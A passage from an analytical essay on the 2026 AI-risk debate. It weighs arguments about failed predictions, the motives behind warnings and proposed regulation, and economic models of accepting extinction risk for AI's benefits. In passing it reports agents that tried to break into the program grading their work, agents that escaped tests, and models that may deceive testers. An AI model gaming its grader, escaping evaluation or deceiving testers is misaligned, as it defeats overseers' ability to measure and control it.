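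Altman made the clearest argument that month from AI's present usefulness. Four days after his "sobering" remark, he told the same Axios reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company, because AI gave anyone "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He gave the example of a person who had used an earlier model to build software and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month. The Next Web noted that Americans had filed more than three million applications for new businesses in the first half of 2026, the most since records began in 2005. But that boom started during the Covid pandemic, before chatbots were very useful, so the figure is weak evidence of AI's effect.

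Altman did not use any of this to deny the danger. Amodei wanted to slow AI down even though he also expected enormous benefits from it. He opened his essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years earlier.

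### Predictions that did not come true

A common reply to the warnings is that people have heard such things before. In *The death of humanity*, an essay Fortune published in October, Messer (2026) argued that AI "doomers" had changed their story. From about 2013 to 2023, he wrote, they predicted that AI would destroy jobs, and when the jobs did not disappear, they began in late 2023 to warn that it would destroy humanity.

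Messer is right that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but some of his supporting figures are weaker than he suggests. He writes that US unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 per cent through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 4.0 per cent in January 2025, so it had risen by about half a percentage point if Messer's figure of 4.5 per cent for August 2026 is correct. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that the rate was back at 4.0 per cent in November. Both changes are far smaller than the collapse that people had feared.

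He also cites the 178,000 jobs added in March as a sign of health, but a single month is poor evidence either way, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. His figure of 107,200 net jobs created by AI in 2024 is less than 0.1 per cent of US employment. He quotes Massenkoff and McCrory without mentioning their tentative evidence about the hiring of young people, and the Danish records he relies on end in 2024.

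Messer's argument from inflation is less convincing. He takes high inflation as a sign of strong demand and plentiful jobs, and says AI on the scale the doomers predicted would have produced the opposite. But he also mentions wars, tariffs and oil supply shocks, all of which can raise prices without creating jobs.

#### Whether the story changed

Messer's history of the warnings is wrong in important ways. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out in May 2023, not late in the year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, near the start of what Messer calls the wave about jobs, and I. J. Good had described runaway self-improvement in 1965. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. Warnings about work also continued after those about extinction became prominent, and Amodei still listed serious economic disruption among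 the dangers in September 2026.

Some people did make both kinds of prediction. Altman funded a study of basic income and later signed the extinction statement. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists still have plenty of work. The charge cannot apply to everyone who now warns of catastrophe, though, since Coxon was about 14 when Messer's first wave began.

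#### What one failed forecast shows about another

Hinton's mistake is a reason to put less trust in his predictions about timing. It is weaker evidence about whether people could lose control of a far more capable system, because a forecast about radiologists also depends on how hospitals use the technology. A model can become very good at reading scans while doctors, insurers and regulators change little. Since ChatGPT appeared, capabilities have risen quickly while employment has barely changed, which suggests that many forecasters misjudged adoption.

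That error could still matter to the argument about catastrophe. If a scenario requires companies to hand most of the economy over to AI within a few years, the slow change in employment is evidence against it. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of an accident inside a laboratory or an attack by people who do not need anyone's permission to use AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander examined the general form of the argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was responding to people who point out that rulers once feared coffee would cause disorder, and infer that fears about AI are equally foolish. He answered that a list of false alarms cannot show that AI belongs on it, because someone else could list warnings that proved correct. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for instance, and it broke apart shortly after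 take-off.

A fair comparison would include all warnings of a similar kind, regardless of how they turned out. People would disagree about which kind to use. Fears of new technology in general would probably include many false alarms, as Andreessen's history of moral panics implies. Warnings by engineers about their own product would be a smaller group, and might have a better record. Warnings that people acted on would also be hard to classify. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments restricted those chemicals in time to prevent the worst damage, so it would be a mistake to count that warning as a failed prediction.

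Critics can cite closer comparisons than coffee. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. These cases are good reasons to ask for evidence before accepting the next warning, particularly when it comes with a call for drastic measures.

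#### Predictions that held up

Not all the early predictions failed. In 2016 Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described several ways a learning system might do something its designers did not intend. One was "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing the job. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. Ten years later, according to Amodei, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the program grading their work.

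This prediction was specific and came years before anyone had built such agents. Its success supports the people who expected systems to exploit badly chosen goals. It does not confirm that such faults will lead to extinction, because a system can cheat on a test without having any chance of overpowering the people who set it. Those who feared catastrophe were right about some of the faults, but their expectation that systems would take instructions too literally has been less accurate.

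Some critics say that predictions of extinction cannot be proved wrong. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls them "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death. Vermeer and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer's objection is hard to combine with Messer's, because if nobody can test the claim that AI will cause extinction, steady employment has not refuted it.

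Some claims from September have dates. Amodei's fear about the internet covers a period ending in September 2027, and Coxon wrote of danger by the end of the decade. Both used "could", so a quiet year would not strictly prove either of them wrong. But it should make people somewhat less worried, especially if agents become much more capable in that time without behaving worse.

#### No one records a correct prediction of extinction

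Extinction also differs from unemployment in that nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of it. The science writer Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, points out that people who shrug off predictions of doomsday will be "wrong exactly once", and nobody will be left to tell them so. Any prediction of human extinction whose date has passed must therefore look false to the people alive to check it.

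A civilisation that faces ten separate dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of wiping it out, has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. If it does, its historians will find ten apparently mistaken warnings of extinction, just as they would if the dangers had never been real. They may wrongly conclude that such warnings are worthless.

This explains why the failure of every prediction so far is less reassuring than it looks, but it gives no reason to believe any of them. A preacher who predicts the end of the world every year could make the same argument. It also applies only to extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record that someone had predicted it, so the fact that AI hasn't caused one is limited evidence against such predictions. Orsi himself thinks extinction is quite unlikely and worries more that AI will make incompetent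 criminals competent.

### Who gains from a warning

Messer also questions motives, writing that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. Others suspect a commercial purpose. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that sceptics see the companies' warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Buyers may well infer that a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe can also do routine office work.

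A speaker's motives affect how much we should learn from a claim, but not whether it is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears an executive warn of one. If executives would be three times as likely to give such a warning when the danger was real, the estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. If they would give the same warning either way because it sells software, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent, because the warning is not evidence for or against the danger.

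The same test applies to people who offer reassurance. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that fill data centres and would lose sales if its customers slowed down. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI software to sales teams, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. If a financial interest is enough to dismiss a warning, it is also enough to dismiss their reassurances, which leaves the evidence about the technology.

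One company can also benefit from saying both things. The Next Web argued that OpenAI needed the public to believe both Altman's optimism about start-ups and his warning about the next models. The optimism countered growing hostility to AI, while the warning presented OpenAI as a responsible company that lawmakers could leave alone. That may explain why he said both in the same week, but it gives no reason to think that either was false.

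#### People who give up money

A warning is harder to explain as marketing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, and he told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His sacrifice was limited, because he had worked there only briefly and still held shares in OpenAI. But he attacked OpenAI in the same posts, so he was not obviously promoting either company. His choice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he may still have been mistaken.

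Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. Outsiders have trouble weighing that claim because they cannot see what the company would have earned otherwise. In its draft prospectus, which leaked at the end of September, Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares do not usually give such a warning, but it reveals little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers put every risk they can think of into these documents so that investors cannot later sue for having been misled.

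The charge of marketing also does not apply to everyone. Hinton, who left his job at Google in 2023, told the BBC in the week after Coxon resigned that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". Most of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues do not run AI companies. They may have other motives, such as wanting to see their field as important, but a company's share sale cannot explain their answers.

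#### Election tactics

Payments, shared drafts or planning before 8 September would be evidence for Sacks's theory of a coordinated operation, but Basu's report of his remarks mentions none. Democrats did use the warnings to argue for regulation, with elections less than two months away. But politicians take advantage of most big news stories, so this does not show that Democrats arranged the warnings.

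Several facts count against the theory. Amodei had been giving Axios similar warnings for years, including years without an election. Cruz, a Republican, also called for guardrails. Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" about public hostility and afraid that both parties would rush to stop AI. If the laboratories had planned the outcry, they had damaged their own interests. An outside group could still have encouraged it, but the resignation was dramatic and came a few weeks after agents had escaped from their tests, which is enough to explain the attention it attracted.

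#### Why an industry might ask for rules

The suspicion that companies want favourable regulation has better support. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic also wants the government to require testing and audits that the company already carries out, so the new costs would fall mainly on its competitors.

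Karpf is particularly doubtful about placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit their supervisors. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators would not be independent if the company's funders paid them as much as its staff, and that if they earned a fifth as much, many would want a job there. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

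These are strong objections to the plan, but Karpf still wants the government to regulate AI, by writing the rules itself and making companies liable for the harm they cause. Trump and Karpf both distrust the executives, yet Trump infers that regulation is unnecessary and Karpf infers that it should be stricter, so distrust of the executives is not enough to settle which of them is right.

On 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced. He meant this as criticism of the AI executives' business sense. Their calls for regulation could also suggest that they are sincere, because people do not normally ask for rules that would ruin them unless they fear something worse. A cynic could reply that the executives know the rules would not ruin them and would hurt smaller competitors more.

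The cynic can point to earlier cases of companies supporting regulation out of self-interest. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the federal government power over tobacco products. Rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the market leader. Philip Morris had a selfish reason to want the law, but cigarettes were deadly whatever its motive.

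Trump's question also conflicts with the suspicion that the warnings are a bid for advantage. A rule can't both bankrupt the companies and make them money by protecting them from competition, so a critic has to choose between these accounts for any particular rule.

Amodei's own description of his plan doesn't support the idea that it would bring ruin or require great sacrifice. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. In November he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself, but he still opposed a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Such a limit would hurt the leading company badly if its rivals could use the time to catch up, but it would preserve the company's lead if they all had to slow down equally.

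Anthropic would give better evidence of sincerity by slowing down alone, or by supporting a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei argues against slowing down alone because a company in the lead has more influence over how others behave. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify staying ahead at almost any level of danger. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would persuade him of that, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic would give up by keeping the promise.

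## How to weigh benefits against a chance of catastrophe

If AI assistants are valuable but their successors might kill everyone, people have to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit. Governments make smaller decisions of this kind when they set rules for roads, factories and medicines, and many use the value of a statistical life to do so. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of death each year. Together they receive $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. The value of a statistical life for these workers is therefore $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use.

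### A simple sum

If AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the expected toll would be 340,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion, or 35 times the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States in 2024, which was about $97 billion. The latest estimate of the surplus is $183 billion a year, and the expected loss would still be about 19 times as large. On that estimate, the average American would be accepting an expected loss of $10,000 for a benefit of about $540 a year.

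The result of this sum depends on the 0.1 per cent chance, which is only an assumption, so people can get whichever answer they like by choosing a different probability. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be $3.4 billion, a small fraction of one year's benefit. The expected loss and the benefit are equal at a chance of about one in 19,000.

The calculation also compares a single loss with one year of benefit, although the benefit recurs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a steady $183 billion a year is worth about $3.7 trillion today, slightly more than the loss, and more if the benefit grows. But if AI brought a new 0.1 per cent risk every year, it would be right to compare each year's risk with that year's benefit.

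The $10 million figure is also doubtful as a price for extinction. It is based on the money individuals accept for taking small risks, and someone who would accept $10,000 for a 0.1 per cent chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death. Extinction would also destroy the family and country that survive a worker's death in an accident, and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later, so $10 million per person may be too low.

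The most serious problem is that the two figures apply to different decisions. If Americans gave up ChatGPT, they would lose the surplus, but developers in the United States or elsewhere could still build the later systems that the warnings are about.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of the choice that includes future growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as people run it, but brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. If they run it for T years, starting from consumption c₀, then

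consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumed that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. People choose only how long to run the AI, which the model calls T.

Running AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g and brings a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones expressed the value of a year of life as a number of years of consumption, v. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It pays to continue while g is greater than δ × v, and to stop when

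g = δ × v

The size of the population cancels out, because every person shares in both the gain and the danger.

If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, people should continue until v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer, because they have a better life to lose and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on their risk aversion, which economists describe with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

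With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent above today's level. That takes about 4.5 years at the same growth rate, and the chance of survival is 96 per cent.

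| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop at once in all three cases, because the ratio of g to δ falls to 5 and v is already higher than that. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up", and doubling δ changes the answer from 40 years to none. The model therefore can't determine whether people should stop AI, but it shows which facts and values the decision depends on.

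Growth of 10 per cent a year is also a generous assumption, since US living standards have risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years and AI has barely changed that rate so far. If AI added only one percentage point a year, the same rule would allow a yearly extinction risk of at most about 0.17 per cent.

Jones doubts that logarithmic utility is right here. It implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Much of economics assumes that people are more risk averse than logarithmic utility implies (a γ above 1). In lecture slides, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than economists usually assume. If they are, the people who build AI may take chances that most others would refuse. In the model, poor people also have more reason than rich people to accept the risk, because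 extra consumption would improve their lives more.

#### If AI also lengthened lives

The results change a great deal if AI improves medicine. In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and if humanity survives, it enjoys the benefits from then on. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting, first when AI only raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, and then when it also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

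| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 per cent risk of extinction, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives the more they already have. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, and people can compare them directly with the years that extinction would take. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has reason to accept some danger from AI if AI reduces their total chance of dying.

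The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. It holds only if AI doubles the human lifespan, which is far beyond anything assistants have achieved, and if the dangerous systems are the only way to get the cures. If researchers could get the cures from safer or more specialised AI, or get them later at less risk, the 29 per cent would no longer apply. Jones left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

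### How much to spend on safety

People can also reduce the risk without giving up AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI development will continue and asked how much of its income the United States should spend on making AI safer. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost about 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

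Jones then assumed that AI brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of a decade, that safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. In his model, the best level of spending was 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 per cent, although in a third of them it was best to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the risk is 0.1 per cent, the figure used in the simple sum, and his other assumptions stay the same. Even when the expected loss is large, spending is justified only if it would reduce that loss by enough to be worth the cost.

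His 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the $10 million he assigns to a life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at that value. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model treats ten years of lower consumption as one year when it compares them with the value of life.

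A simpler test, which avoids the problem, is how much safety research would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Spending 1 per cent of GDP on it for one year would cost about $850 per person, or nearly $300 billion in total. At $10 million per life, the benefit would equal that cost if the research cut the chance of everyone's death by about one in 12,000. No one knows whether it could do that, but the first projects a government funded would probably achieve more per dollar than the last ones.

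### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent AI might learn to cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this figure to argue that building such a system is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because people will also die if it is not built.

Bostrom assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

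(1 − chance of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever the chance of disaster is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would take a 97 per cent chance of death for a small chance of living to 1,400, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that they should. The inequality treats all years as equally valuable and leaves out the option of waiting. His later models allow the value of years to vary and include the option to wait. In the simplest of these models, safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. The table lists some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that would give people now alive the longest expected lives.

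| Yearly fall in the danger | 5% danger at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the danger of catastrophe is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in forty. But Bostrom also assumes that one person in forty dies each year, so the gain and loss are about equal and a long wait is not worthwhile. If the danger is 50 per cent, the same wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent, which far outweighs the loss from a year's deaths.

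The assumed death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5 per cent. People alive today have 40 years left on average, but few of them will die soon and many will die later. For a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months with the model's death rate and about eleven years with a constant rate of 0.8 per cent. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but the wait would still be much longer than eight months.

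The best time to launch also depends on other assumptions. If the danger is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. When Bostrom discounted future years by 3 per cent a year, the best wait became 29 years. It fell back to zero when he also assumed that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, then rose to 4.4 years when he added moderate risk aversion. Bostrom says the adjustments leave the basic pattern intact, which is true of many of his cases but not of this one.

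Bostrom's practical suggestion is more cautious than the 97 per cent figure. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it directly, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy would work only if developers could study the system without losing control of it and were willing to hold it back while competitors caught up.

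Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, though several apply more to a worldwide ban than to one company pausing while it is ahead of its rivals.

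The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the models count only people alive today and consider little except the length and quality of their lives. Many people also want their grandchildren to be born, or want humanity to continue. He thinks an average person would probably reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

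Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse its focus on existing people as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a sensible view. A critic in that discussion expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan in support of acceleration anyway. That would misuse the paper, but the deaths it counts are real, and anyone who proposes a long delay has to take them into account.

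### Very small chances of very large losses

Some critics think warnings of extinction exploit a weakness in expected-value reasoning known as Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a quadrillion happy days in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can promise a reward so large that, on average, you would gain by paying. Most people would keep the wallet, so they reject the idea that a large enough reward is worth pursuing however unlikely it is.

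Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that if releasing a new model had a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 on average. If we also count the 10,000 trillion people who Bostrom once estimated could live on Earth in future, the average rises to 10 billion. With Bostrom's higher estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ would imply trillions of deaths. Anyone who took such tiny chances seriously could never cross a road, since that might also start a chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström would give the 8,000 deaths great weight but would not forbid the release on that basis alone.

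The comparison with the mugger fails if the chance of catastrophe is close to what AI researchers estimate. The median answers in their largest survey were 5 and 10 per cent. Americans reasonably wear seat belts although their yearly chance of dying on the road is less than one in 8,000. The survey estimates may be too high, but that is a dispute about evidence.

Pascal's mugging is a better comparison for claims about very small reductions in the risk. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. On that basis, supporters of almost any project with some connection to AI safety could claim it was worth more than curing malaria, and nobody could check. Someone can reject such claims and still support a measure that would plausibly cut a 5 per cent risk by a tenth.

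### Precaution

Another approach is to decide in advance who has to prove their case. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted the precautionary principle for the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this version supports cost-effective measures before anyone has proved that AI is dangerous, but it does not require a ban.

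Häggström goes further and wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict development. Häggström's requirement would be very hard to meet because, as he points out, no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, and some models may deceive their testers. For now, requiring such proof might amount to banning the most capable new models.

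A strict version of the principle also leaves no permissible choice in Bostrom's surgery example. If people must avoid every action that might lead to irreversible harm, they must not build superintelligence, because it could kill everyone, but they also must not delay it, because patients it could have cured would die.

Extinction is permanent, whereas a society that waits too long can still build the system later, although many people will have died in the meantime. This difference is a reason to wait if people will use the time to learn something. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a technology with large benefits can be best when its harms are hard to reverse.

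People could agree on a maximum acceptable risk instead of demanding proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter" and has put his own at 2 per cent. He would not halt AI development over a smaller chance of extinction, because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns that such a limit must apply to AI development as a whole, not to each new model. If every release had a 2 per cent chance of ending the world, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

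### People not yet born

These calculations depend heavily on whether we count future generations. Suppose a one-year delay would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. But the delay could lead to more deaths than that if superintelligence would have prevented many of the 62 million deaths that occur in a year. If we also count 10,000 trillion future people, the same delay would save about 10 trillion lives on average, and the deaths during the delay would hardly affect the result.

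Bostrom has reached opposite conclusions depending on whose interests he counts. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technological development could be best for humanity as a whole if it made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper is more favourable to speed because it leaves out everyone not yet born.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for accelerating AI for the sake of billions of people alive today, who would gain better medicine and greater prosperity. He notes that people rarely demand a justification in terms of the next billion years outside debates about AI. He is right that governments seldom plan that far ahead, but few of their decisions could end the human species, so ordinary practice is a weak guide to decisions about AI.

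Even so, counting future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In Jones's first study of the problem, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, valuing the future more highly lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when AI brought only wealth. When AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. He gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespan for ever. Someone who adds up all the years that people live, and values them equally, should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange.

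The 50 per cent result assumes that people must take the gamble now or never get the longer lives. If people could get longer lives a century later at much less risk, someone who cared equally about all generations should wait, because a century is a tiny part of humanity's possible future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept a higher risk.

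Jones points out another limit of his approach. His calculations treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. People can hold this view without believing in trillions of future people, as long as they care somewhat whether there are any.

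People who want AI to slow down may not need to appeal to concern for the distant future. Häggström is sympathetic to that concern but now considers the appeal impractical and roundabout. He argues that if AI might kill everyone by 2030, people alive today have enough reason to prevent it.

### Consent

All these calculations add up gains and losses as if one person were choosing for themselves, but a few people at a few companies would impose the risk on everyone else. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should save five minutes by jumping over an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing them. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody, and that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

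Doctors need the informed consent of every patient they operate on, but that rule can't work for a technology that affects the whole world, because one refusal would stop any large project. Letting a majority decide would still expose the minority to a danger they had rejected. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, either from a solid majority of the world's population or through elections in which well-informed voters consider the risk. No country has held such an election, although surveys give some idea of how many people want AI to slow down.

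The need for consent also applies to delay. A healthy 30-year-old might prefer to wait twenty years for a safer system, while someone with terminal cancer might accept a large risk for a chance of a cure next year. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from speed. A majority that voted to wait would impose a loss on them, just as a company that hurries imposes a danger on everyone.

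A vote would still be fairer than letting the companies decide, because they receive much of the profit and bear only a small part of the danger. People who lose a vote can also try to persuade others before the next one, which they can't do if a company releases a system that kills everyone.

### What a particular rule would cost

Governments usually have to decide whether to require an audit, delay a release or limit a certain kind of research, rather than choose between all of AI and none of it. The total value of AI assistants matters much less to such a decision than how much of that value people would lose under the rule and how much safer the rule would make them.

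Some safety rules would barely affect people who use AI assistants. If companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, ChatGPT would work as before. Outside audits would cost developers money and might take them some time. If governments stopped the training of more capable models, companies could use the spare chips to run current assistants faster, but people would miss out on improvements, including any cures. A ban on agents would take away a product that millions of people already use.

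In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated what customers would lose in a slowdown. He modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety, and took his main assumptions from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control during that time.

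In Gan's cheapest plan, the laboratory spends seven and a half months using all its computing power for safety research, and then develops AI at the original pace. It can do both because its computing power doubles every six months, so development takes a smaller share of that power when it is done later. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.1 per cent over five years, because most of the value comes later. Under a stricter plan, meant to keep the risk low even if safety research proves less productive, customers lose 13 per cent of the value over five years and all of it in the first two.

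These figures probably overstate the cost of slowing down, because Gan does not discount future services for the chance that a catastrophe prevents anyone from using them. But the figures depend on a guess about how quickly safety research makes AI safer. If the research achieved nothing, a rule that slowed development by limiting computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points in this scenario, because the laboratory would operate dangerous models for longer. A slowdown is therefore worth much more if developers use the time to make AI safer.

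The same method works for a milder rule, such as requiring safety tests that delay every new model by three months. The US consumer surplus from generative AI grew by about $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If all of that growth came from better models and continued at the same rate, the delay would cost users about $17 billion a year. At $10 million per life, the tests would be worth that cost if they cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed every American by about one in 200,000. The true cost to users would be lower, because much of the growth came from new users rather than better models.

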